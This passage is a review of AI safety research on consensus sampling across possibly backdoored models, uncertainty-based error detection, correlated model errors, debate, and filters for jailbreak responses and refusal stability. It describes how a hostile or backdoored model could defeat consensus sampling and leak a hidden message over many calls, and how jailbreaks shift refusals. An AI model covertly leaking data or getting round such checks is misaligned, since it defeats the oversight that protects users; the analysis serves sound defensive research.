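The probability that a round releases something is $Z = \sum_y g(y)$, and the procedure abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. If $Z$ is tiny, it is safe but useless. Kalai and colleagues bound $Z$ from below by the overlap between safe models. For a group $J$ of models, the overlap is

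$$\Delta(J) = \sum_y \min_{i \in J} p_i(y)$$

which is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if no output is possible under all of them.

Suppose that a majority of the models are safe, and take any $k-s+1$ of the safe ones as the group $J$. Only $s-1$ models are outside the group, so the $s$ models with the lowest probabilities for an output must include at least one member of the group. It follows that $p_{(s)}(y)$ is at least as large as the smallest probability within the group. Since $g(y)$ is at least $p_{(s)}(y)/s$, summing over all outputs gives $Z \ge \Delta(J)/s$, and therefore

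$$\Pr[\text{abstain}] \le \left(1 - \frac{\Delta(J)}{s}\right)^R$$

In this analysis, the developer can choose the group with the largest overlap without having to identify it in practice. More rounds lower the abstention rate but raise the bound on risk. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk relative to the safe models.

### A worked case

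Take three models, two of them safe, and three possible outputs.

| | A | B | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of all three | 0.363 | 0.297 | 0.340 |
| Mean of the two smallest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability of release once drawn | 69% | 67% | 3% |

Picking a model at random would give the unsafe output 34% of the time. Consensus sampling draws it just as often but discards it 97% of the time. The means of the two smallest probabilities for each output add up to $Z = 0.46$, the chance that the procedure accepts a given draw. With up to $R = 4$ draws, it abstains with probability $0.54^4$, or 8.5%. It releases the unsafe output with probability $(1 - 0.085) \times 0.01/0.46$, or 1.99%, against a guaranteed maximum of 4 × 0.01 = 4%. The overlap between the two safe models is 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.01 =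 0.91, so the abstention bound is $(1 - 0.455)^4$, or 8.8%, close to the actual 8.5%.

| Rounds | Abstains | Unsafe output | Bound on unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 1.00% | 1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 1.54% | 2% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 1.99% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 2.16% | 8% |

Either safe model on its own would produce the unsafe output only 1% of the time. The additional risk and the abstentions come from not knowing which two models are safe.

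Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, with one of three sources hiding a fictitious credit card number in every picture it made. Choosing a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling released none over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With so few prompts, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. They also acknowledge that the test was easy. Their simulated attacker put all its probability on its own picture, and the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely.

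### What the theorem requires

The first requirement is that enough models are safe. If model 2 in the worked case behaved like model 3, the two of them would outvote model 1. The procedure would then release the unsafe output 94% of the time and abstain the other 6%, whereas picking a model at random would give the unsafe output 67% of the time. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees nothing, because the mean risk of the two "safest" models is now 0.505 and four times that is more than 1. A shared weakness is enough to cause this, even if the models don't collude. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. To defeat the method, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than $k-s$ of the models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

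Long texts are a problem because different models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long text. Suppose that two safe models differ only in a habit of style, such as how often they choose one punctuation mark over another. One model picks the first mark 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 after one such choice, 0.49 after 11 independent choices, and about 0.04 after 101. With a hostile third model and four rounds, the procedure could then abstain about 92% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that real models may do better, because a good model continues whatever convention the text already uses. Still, earlier experiments on copyright protection by Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and short factual answers are more promising. For longer outputs,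 Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay close to a common reference model, but leave this mostly to future work.

The bound also applies to a single prompt, so the risk accumulates over repeated calls. A 1.99% risk per call gives about a 63% chance of at least one unsafe output in 50 independent calls. A hostile model could also spread a hidden message over many calls. The paper proves that such a model can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per call, about 2.3 bits for $R = 4$, but at that rate a 67-bit card number from the image test could in principle leak in about 29 calls. The theorem does not cover harms that arise only over many interactions or that affect society as a whole, because they do not correspond to any set of unsafe outputs.

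### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling achieves its safety by abstaining too often, and that a system for mathematics, programming or medical diagnosis has to produce something. The paper's alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It runs the same $R$ rounds but records every rejected output and its probability of release. If all rounds fail, it starts a "trace phase", in which it shortlists at most $s$ of the rejected outputs that came closest to release and returns the one with the highest sum of its $k-s$ largest model probabilities.

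The bound on risk acquires a second term:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}] \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

Here $\mu(U)$ is the mean risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the probability that the trace phase returns an unsafe output. The quantity $(1-Z)^R$ is the old abstention rate. It shrinks as $R$ grows, so the paper treats the second term as negligible. But the rate is far from negligible when models overlap little, and raising $R$ to shrink it increases the first term.

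The paper reports that, in simulations where a minority of models were unsafe, the "safe rate" rose from 20% under consensus sampling to 83% under the new method. This rate is the share of all runs that end with an output from a safe model, so every abstention counts as a failure, and consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs. The remaining figures imply that outputs from unsafe models rose from about 8% to 17% of all runs but fell from about 28% to 17% of released outputs. The relevant comparison depends on whether abstaining is itself harmful in the application. The safe rate also differs from the measure in the theorem, because an unsafe model can produce a harmless output that the safe models would also have given.

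In the worked case with $R = 4$, the new method releases the unsafe output in about 6% to 8% of runs, depending on whether its record keeps duplicates, compared with 2% for consensus sampling. The entire increase comes from the 8.5% of runs in which consensus sampling would have abstained. The unsafe output is often on the shortlist in those runs. Whenever it is, the new method returns it, because model 3 gives it a probability of 1 and no model gives A or B more than 0.59.

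## Experiments on wrong answers

Proofs about voting and abstention rely on probabilities that nobody knows for a real model. Researchers therefore measure how often a model's answers vary when it is wrong. They ask it questions with known answers, sample several replies to each, and check whether the replies vary more on the questions it gets wrong. The replies usually vary more on those questions, but for a sizeable share of errors they do not vary at all.

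### Where disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the ungrouped word strings and 0.70 for P(True). Grouping therefore improved the ranking considerably, but semantic entropy still put about a fifth of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order.

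Results on more recent models are similar. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, took five answers to each of 130 prompts from four commercial models and used the entropy of the final answers as the score. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The 95% interval for GPT-4o is wide, from 0.51 to 0.77, because the model made few errors. Semantic entropy did no better, but the comparison provides little evidence about free text, because Arana and colleagues computed semantic entropy by exact matching, which they concede makes it practically the same as answer entropy on such tasks.

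Their overall figures are also better than the results on ordinary questions. The AUROC was 0.68 on grade-school math and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, but 0.96 on prompts with a formal constraint, such as listing three colors as a JSON array. For those prompts, a program checked whether each of five replies met the constraint, and the score measured how far the five verdicts agreed. A system that has such a program can reject the replies that fail the check, so it doesn't need an agreement score.

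*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) compared stated confidence, token probabilities and hidden activations as signs that a model's answer is right. The best of them had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC was near chance for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.78 for the 7-billion model. For the 72-billion model, it was 0.81 on science exam questions but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Sampling-based uncertainty reached an AUROC of about 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B, and raising the number of samples to 24 did not improve it.

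### Errors that a model repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that vary between samples from errors that a model repeats. Larger models make far fewer of the varying errors, but the repeated ones stay about as frequent or become more common. All four types of detector in the study had serious trouble detecting the repeated errors.

The check therefore helps less as models improve. Suppose that a small model gives varying wrong answers on 20% of questions and a consistent wrong answer on 5%, while a larger model gives varying wrong answers on only 5% and a consistent wrong answer on the same 5% as the small model. A check that catches every varying error and withholds nothing else lowers the small model's error rate from 25% to about 6%, but the larger model's only from 10% to about 5%.

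*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, contains two sets of documents for each question. The Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to answer incorrectly with the second set if it had answered incorrectly with the first than if it had answered correctly. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. The paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

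The ratio does not support so strong a conclusion, because questions differ in difficulty. A model with no false beliefs could err at random half the time on the hardest tenth of questions and 2% of the time on the rest. It would still be about 8 times as likely to get one version of a question wrong after getting the other wrong as after getting it right. Telling a false belief from a guess requires knowing whether the model gave the *same* wrong answer twice.

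### Voting on graduate science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how consistent errors affect a majority vote. The test used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice set in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. Bahuguna counted a question as a "backfire" if a vote over 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample.

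Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Before analysing 151 of the 198 questions, Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions. The prediction held for both models on those 151.

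Qwen's backfire rate of 57% mostly reflects how hard the questions are for this model, whose vote was wrong on 63% of them. Voting still slightly improves the chance of a correct answer on a question picked at random from the set. But it also makes the remaining errors more uniform, so a user who asks again is more likely to get the same wrong answer.

#### Why the gates did not help

Bahuguna also tried to predict, for each question, whether a large vote was worth taking. The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it took the full vote of 64. For both models, its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote's, and it used about a third fewer samples. The gate's design largely explains the similar accuracy, since an answer that six of eight samples share will nearly always win a vote of 64 as well.

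The entropy gate did no better. It averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each whole response. If the average across four samples was low, it returned their majority answer, and otherwise it took the full vote.

In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna explained both failures by saying that confidence on these problems does not indicate correctness. The second version withdrew this as an explanation for both, because the entropy gate had been measuring how predictable the prose was rather than confidence in the answer. Qwen's responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter. In a subsample, the mean entropy was 0.2232 nats with that token and 0.2237 without it, while the answer token alone averaged 0.0536.

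Bahuguna then examined the answer token, for Qwen only. Even samples that contradicted the majority gave their letter with a median margin of at least 20.4 nats over the next option, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. This is probably because the reasoning already determines the answer by the time the model writes the letter, though Bahuguna inferred this and did not observe it. The margin did not distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones within a single question. It differed slightly across questions, where 82% of correct samples and 76% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10 nats. A system that decides which questions not to answer needs the comparison across questions, but a six-point difference would not filter out many wrong answers.

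For the failure of agreement, Bahuguna now offers no explanation. The paper does report how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement:

| Agreement rate | Questions (Qwen) | Majority right (Qwen) | Questions (Llama) | Majority right (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

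Neither gate could abstain, but these figures give a rough estimate of what abstention would have done. With a threshold of 0.75, Qwen would answer 30% of the questions and get 47% of those wrong, compared with 63% if it answered everything. This is an improvement, but the error rate is still too high to be safe. Llama would answer 18% of the questions and get 71% of those wrong, compared with 69% without the threshold. Llama got 10 of its 35 high-agreement answers right, and with so few cases its true accuracy on such answers could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. High agreement is therefore not strong evidence that Llama is right, but the data don't establish that it makes a wrong answer more likely.

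#### Two small models

Llama's single-sample accuracy of 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its most common answer to many of these questions is close to arbitrary. When a frontier model gets most questions right, its most common answer is usually correct, so voting can lower accuracy only on the remaining questions. Neither model in the study was trained to reason at length before answering.

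Bahuguna tried to add three models with such training but could not. One was unavailable from the hosting service. Another spent all 4,096 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and gave no answer, and the third answered only 65% of the time even with four times that limit. A planned replication of the answer-token result on a second model also failed, because 29% of the responses were cut off and the rest were not a fair sample. Workshop reviewers accepted the original voting results but never saw the later analysis. The experiments do not measure how often voting backfires for a frontier model on questions that are hard for that model.

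### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of error, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence although it can give the right one. They tested open-weight models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on trivia and Google search questions.

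The model first answers a plainly worded question six times, once greedily and five times at temperature 0.5. It counts as knowing the answer only if all six replies are right. It then answers the same question after a different introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. If it now gets the question wrong, the test measures its confidence in the wrong answer using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy.

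The threshold for "confident" was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones in the same data, which favors the confidence scores. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had confidence scores above it.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more ordinary prompts, some of which simply asked for accuracy. Gemma-2-9B correctly named a solid with five flat faces as a pentahedron, but answered "pentagon" when instructed to offer fully correct and factual information. Models made such errors on 4% to 14% of the questions they knew, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Of those errors, 9% to 43% were confident. Multiplying the extremes puts confident errors at somewhere between 0.3% and 6% of known questions. Although that rate is low, a system that answers millions of questions would still make many confident errors.

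Confident errors persisted in models of up to 27 billion parameters, the largest size tested in these two studies. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly more confident. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the confidence scores harder to use. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

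Whether the models "know" the answers depends partly on the definition of knowing, since the first step shows only that one wording reliably produces the right reply. *HACK* also reports a test in which a vector was added to the model's internal activations, in a direction associated with correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors on known questions remained.

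Because the answer depends on the wording in these cases, a system that compared answers across different wordings of the prompt would catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses. It would not catch them all, because confident errors recur across prompts more than other errors do. In the earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions under two different introductions, and 27% of all its confident errors occurred under both. The overlap was about 4% for random sets of its errors of the same size.

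### Cross-checking with paraphrases and a second model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks GPT-3.5's answers. It has a model write ten paraphrases of the question, answers each, and counts how many of those answers conflict with the original one. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly denied that 3691 is prime and gave false divisors, but it correctly said yes when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself.

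On a set of questions about prime numbers, ten samples from the original wording detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.66, and paraphrasing raised this to 0.99. On questions about US senators, paraphrasing raised the AUROC from 0.56 to nearly 1. These sets are unusually easy for the method because the right answer is "yes" to every prime-number question and "no" to every senator question, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the false answers themselves by reversing it. Any procedure that makes the model more likely to give the right word will therefore score almost perfectly.

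Two sets of open-ended questions with hand-checked answers are a better guide. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on one and from 0.71 to 0.77 on the other. Adding an open-weight model, Guanaco-33B, as a second source of answers gave 0.88 on the first set but only 0.73 on the second, which is worse than paraphrasing alone. The second model also has to be able to answer the questions. When all the senator answers in the test were false, a check based on Guanaco detected 46% of them and one based on the smaller Falcon-7B detected 21%, because both models often declined to answer for lack of information.

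These models are old, and newer ones depend less on wording. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions reworded without changing their meaning. Depending on the threshold for consistency, GPT-5.5 was consistently wrong on 4.6% to 6.4% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 5.5% to 8.2%. According to Bahuguna's discussion of the results, the questions were about finance, and the models answered about nine in ten correctly. Bahuguna adds that 60% of all errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across the rewordings. More than three quarters of these consistent errors were identical in every version.

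Of all the errors, 47% stayed the same however the question was worded. If the error rate is 10% and a system withholds every answer with a consistency below 0.8, the error rate among the remaining answers is still about 6%, even if the system withholds no correct answers. Paraphrasing catches errors that depend on an accident of wording, which on this evidence are now the minority.

### Errors that different models share

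If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, another model might still disagree with it, but how often this happens depends heavily on the pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models, one built on the other's text model, did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, did so 99.9% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, which makes one frontier model less useful as a check on another.

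On multiple-choice questions, models sometimes agree on a wrong answer by chance. Two models that pick at random among three wrong options will match a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results on 46 GPQA questions, corrected for each model's preferences among the options. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 more often than chance predicts, and the same was true of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched in 6 of 12 cases, against an expected 27%, but 12 cases are too few to be sure. Confidence in the shared errors was high, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. In the financial test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as independent models would.

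*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote between models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but nothing in the votes indicated which one. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors.

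Other results are more encouraging because they show that different models often make different errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran each model five times on GPQA Diamond and measured how often two models' runs gave the same wrong answer, out of all pairings where at least one run was wrong. In four example pairs of models, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The confident errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* also often differed between models, and a detector that used a second model's internal states improved results on them. In *HACK*, errors by different models on questions they both knew overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets.

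These findings are consistent if an odd prompt causes errors in only one model while a tempting wrong option misleads several. A developer adding a second model should therefore measure how much its errors overlap with the first model's on the intended kind of question, since models from different companies can still make the same errors.

### Debate

In a debate, models receive each other's answers and may revise their own. Hu studied a minimal version, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, is told how many of its peers chose a different option, and answers again. Qwen2.5-7B first answered, correctly, that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After being told that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

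A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions and keeps the ones that correct a mistake has to identify right answers. It can do this no better than the confidence scores it relies on, whose AUROC was at most 0.89. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to keep groups from settling on wrong answers to the hardest questions.

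Without a filter, the members' initial answers largely decided the result. On TruthfulQA, groups reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time when most members began with the right answer, and at most 32% of the time when most began with a wrong one. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 members made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%. In the few cases where a minority of such a group was right, it lost to the majority at least 71% of the time.

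Debate thus behaves much like a majority vote, but it has an added drawback for abstention. A split among the models before the discussion is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Discussion may remove the split without improving the answer, so a system that uses agreement as a confidence score should record it before the models confer. Varied opinions also offer some protection during the discussion. A panel that agreed on a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed panel. Hu's models received only the vote count and sometimes their peers' confidence, so a debate in which models also exchange arguments and evidence could turn out differently.

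### What an answer key can measure

All these experiments score models against an answer key, and keys contain mistakes. Suppose a key is wrong on 2% of questions, and a strong model answers those correctly but differs from the key on 10% of questions overall. Then a fifth of its apparent errors are correct answers. These will also look like consistent errors shared between models, because other strong models give the same answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mentions flawed questions as one possible cause of the shared errors it found. As real errors become rarer, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of apparent errors, so the rates for frontier models may be too high. The same effect could partly explain the finding that accurate models make similar errors.

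Results also depend on the choice of questions. GPQA has deliberately plausible wrong options, and TruthfulQA tests popular misconceptions, so both should produce more consistent errors than everyday requests do. An experiment on such a set can show that a score detects errors better than chance, that it does so better than another score on the same questions, or that some errors pass a given check. It can't establish the error rate for a hospital or a law firm, whose questions have a different mix of difficulty.

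Agreement is also easier to define for short answers than for longer text. Two drafts of a contract can reach the same result through different clauses, or differ only in one number that matters. To handle longer text, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions about each claim, and computed the semantic entropy of the answers. Semantic entropy again ranked errors better than the alternatives they tried, but the procedure needs many more calls to a model, and a mistake in splitting the text or wording a question affects the score.

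*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The experiments support a narrower use, which is to flag some of the answers that need a second look. If a model gave the same wrong dose in every sample, that answer would still pass the gate, so answers that pass would need to be checked against the patient's record or a drug reference.

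## Experiments on harmful answers

A model can produce a harmful output as consistently as a harmless one. Suppose it refuses a dangerous request in 95% of samples and complies in 5%, and a jailbreak reverses these percentages. If a system labels each sample as refusal or compliance, the agreement rate is 0.95 both before and after the jailbreak.

A score can still help where safety training has made harmful answers improbable. How well it seems to work in an experiment depends partly on how researchers decide which responses are harmful.

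### Llama 2 in three settings

Tomani and colleagues tested the idea at Meta in 2024 on Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old. They compared four scores: the negative log-likelihood of one response, the predictive entropy (the average negative log-likelihood of several samples), semantic entropy, and the number of hedge words. They applied all four to wrong answers, unanswerable questions and harmful requests.

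Semantic entropy was the best score for detecting wrong answers on most question sets. With the RLHF models, its AUROC was 0.85 on trivia but 0.43 on grade-school math, where no score exceeded 0.60. Withholding the 5% of trivia answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy on the rest from 84.4% to 86.0%, and withholding 25% raised it to 92.6%. Hedge words barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

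For unanswerable questions, such as which color of iPhone Einstein preferred, the number of hedge words was the best signal. Its AUROC was 0.75 with the RLHF model, while the other three scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Responses contained 4.8 hedge words on average when the question was unanswerable and 1.7 when it was answerable. A threshold on this count caught about half of the unanswerable questions and wrongly withheld 10% of the answers to answerable ones. Tomani and colleagues describe this as avoiding half of the hallucinations, but they labeled the questions, not the responses. A reply that nobody knows which color Einstein preferred would therefore count as one to withhold, even though it is a good answer.

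The experiments on harmful requests used two sets of adversarial prompts, AttaQ and AutoDAN, because few others had succeeded against Llama 2. They compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model: the base model, Vicuna (which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared conversations) and the RLHF version. The AUROC ranges below cover the three scores that use probabilities.

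| Model | Safe responses, AttaQ | Safe responses, AutoDAN | AUROC, AttaQ | AUROC, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.4% | 9.0% | 0.43–0.57 | 0.24–0.54 |
| Vicuna | 54.1% | 11.5% | 0.44–0.48 | 0.33–0.68 |
| RLHF | 92.1% | 92.5% | 0.77–0.78 | 0.94–0.99 |

The scores worked well only for the model that was already the safest. For the other two, they were mostly near chance and sometimes worse. On AutoDAN, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.24 for the base model, which means the model usually looked more certain when its response was unsafe. Hedge words did not identify the RLHF model's unsafe responses on either set.

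With the RLHF model, withholding the 10% of responses with the highest negative log-likelihood raised the share of safe responses among those remaining from 92.1% to 95.1% for AttaQ attacks and from 92.5% to 99.4% for AutoDAN attacks. Per 1,000 responses, this would withhold about 35 of the 79 unsafe ones for AttaQ, along with about 65 safe ones, and about 70 of the 75 unsafe ones for AutoDAN.

### Harm, or departure from a stock refusal?

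Tomani and colleagues identified safe responses by searching for the phrases that models use to refuse, so the safe responses were mostly refusals, which tend to be short and similar to each other. Compliant answers are usually longer and can take many forms. A score could separate the two groups by detecting these differences, without measuring harm.

Length alone could have a large effect on the scores, because the negative log-likelihood is summed over tokens rather than averaged. A 200-token answer scores ten times as high as a 20-token refusal with the same token probabilities, whether or not the answer is harmful.

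The keyword labels seem sound. On AutoDAN, they exactly matched the majority verdicts of three human judges. Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, labeled every response in that set as safe. Tomani and colleagues repeated the AttaQ analysis with Llama Guard's labels instead of keywords. The AUROC of negative log-likelihood rose from 0.78 to 0.98, so the signal does not depend on the keywords. But the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, and that of the hedge-word count rose from chance to 0.92. Longer responses have higher negative log-likelihoods and contain more hedge words, so length could explain why these two scores did so well.

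A better test would measure how well the score separates harmful answers from useful answers of similar length. The safety experiment could not test this because both sets consisted of adversarial prompts. For the same reason, most of the "falsely refused" responses were already refusals, and a user loses little when a system replaces one refusal with another. The experiment did not measure how often the filter would withhold an ordinary answer.

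In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) propose a detector that deliberately measures how far a response departs from a refusal. It compares the response with the expected safe behavior and flags anomalies, using a similarity measure sensitive to negation. This sensitivity matters because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ very little as strings. But departing from a refusal is a fault only if the request should have been refused, so a system that uses such a detector on general traffic also needs a way to judge the request.

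### The filter on ordinary traffic

Tomani and colleagues report that on AutoDAN a threshold could catch 99% of unsafe responses while wrongly withholding 10% of safe ones. If a service received a million requests and 100 of them led to unsafe answers, a filter with those rates would withhold 99 unsafe answers and 99,990 safe ones, so only about one withheld answer in a thousand would be unsafe. At the AttaQ rates, 70% and 30%, it would withhold 70 unsafe answers and about 300,000 safe ones.

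The same filter looks far better on a test set where 7.5% of responses are unsafe. Out of 1,000 responses, it would withhold 74 unsafe ones and 93 safe ones. The filter is no more accurate on the test set, but harmful answers are 750 times as common there. For half of the answers withheld from the million to be unsafe, the filter could wrongly withhold only about one harmless answer in 10,000.

A developer could still use a filter with many false alarms to choose which answers get a slower and more expensive check. Suppose this second check catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Applied to everything, it would stop 90 unsafe answers and about 10,000 harmless ones. Applied only to the roughly 100,000 answers that the filter flagged, it would stop 89 unsafe answers and about 1,000 harmless ones, at a tenth of the cost. This assumes that the two checks' errors are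 independent, which the developer would have to test.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi reports that commercial safety classifiers also lack a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Punjabi tested five classifiers, including OpenAI Moderation and Llama Guard 4, on 150 harmless prompts from sets that test for excessive refusal. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected some harmless paraphrases.

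Punjabi proposes to control the false alarm rate with a permutation test, which ranks the score of a new prompt among the scores of $n$ harmless paraphrases. If the new prompt is also harmless and exchangeable with the paraphrases, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The lowest false alarm rate the test can guarantee, other than by never raising an alarm, is therefore $1/(n+1)$. A guarantee of one in 10,000 would need 9,999 paraphrases. Again, an unusual but harmless request might not meet the exchangeability condition.

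### How stable refusals are

If a model's refusals vary from run to run, disagreement between samples could be a warning sign. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation in four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered 876 plainly worded harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, giving 70,080 responses in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

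Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts had five responses that did not all get the same label at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of this variation involves partial compliance rather than a switch between refusing and complying. Across all 20 runs, 24.9% of prompts had at least two different labels, but the share fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal and to 17.8% when it was counted as compliance.

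Greedy decoding often produced different text across runs, although it should give the same text every time. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in all five runs for 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Larsen suspects that rounding differences in the graphics processors caused the variation. Claude, the judge, also labeled identical responses inconsistently. Among the 154 prompts with five identical Qwen responses, it gave mixed labels for nine, so at least nine of the 81 label changes for that model at temperature 0 came from the judge.

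This instability makes safety tests that try each prompt only once less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response drawn from all the temperatures differed from the majority label of the 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. At temperature 0, a single response differed from the majority of five runs for only 1.3% of prompts. At temperature 1, the mismatch was 9.7%. A single test is therefore fairly reliable for a system that always decodes greedily, but less so for one that samples.

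#### Stable models and safe models

Training can make refusals steadier, but the steadiest of the four models Larsen tested refused the fewest requests. Larsen measures stability mainly by the agreement rate, computed on the labels. Gemma 3 12B had the highest rate, 0.965, and refused 78.5% of requests. Qwen 3 8B tied for the lowest, 0.938, and refused 92.5%.

Instability was greatest for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. The average agreement rate was 0.57 for 112 requests involving copyright, 0.86 for hacking and 0.99 for 15 requests involving self-harm. A system that withholds answers when samples disagree would therefore mostly affect borderline requests. That may be useful, but mistakes on some other requests do more damage.

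Larsen also looked at the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied. For these, a user would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance, which corresponds to a model that complies in half of its samples. A majority vote would not help at that rate, but withholding the answer unless three samples agree would help, because all three would comply only 12.5% of the time. At a compliance rate of 95%, all three would comply 86% of the time.

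These were direct requests, not jailbreaks, and larger models may behave differently.

### Harmless requests in different words

Refusals can also change when a prompt is reworded. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 prompts from existing tests of excessive refusal and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, they gave the remaining prompts, about 10,000, to nine models at temperature 0.

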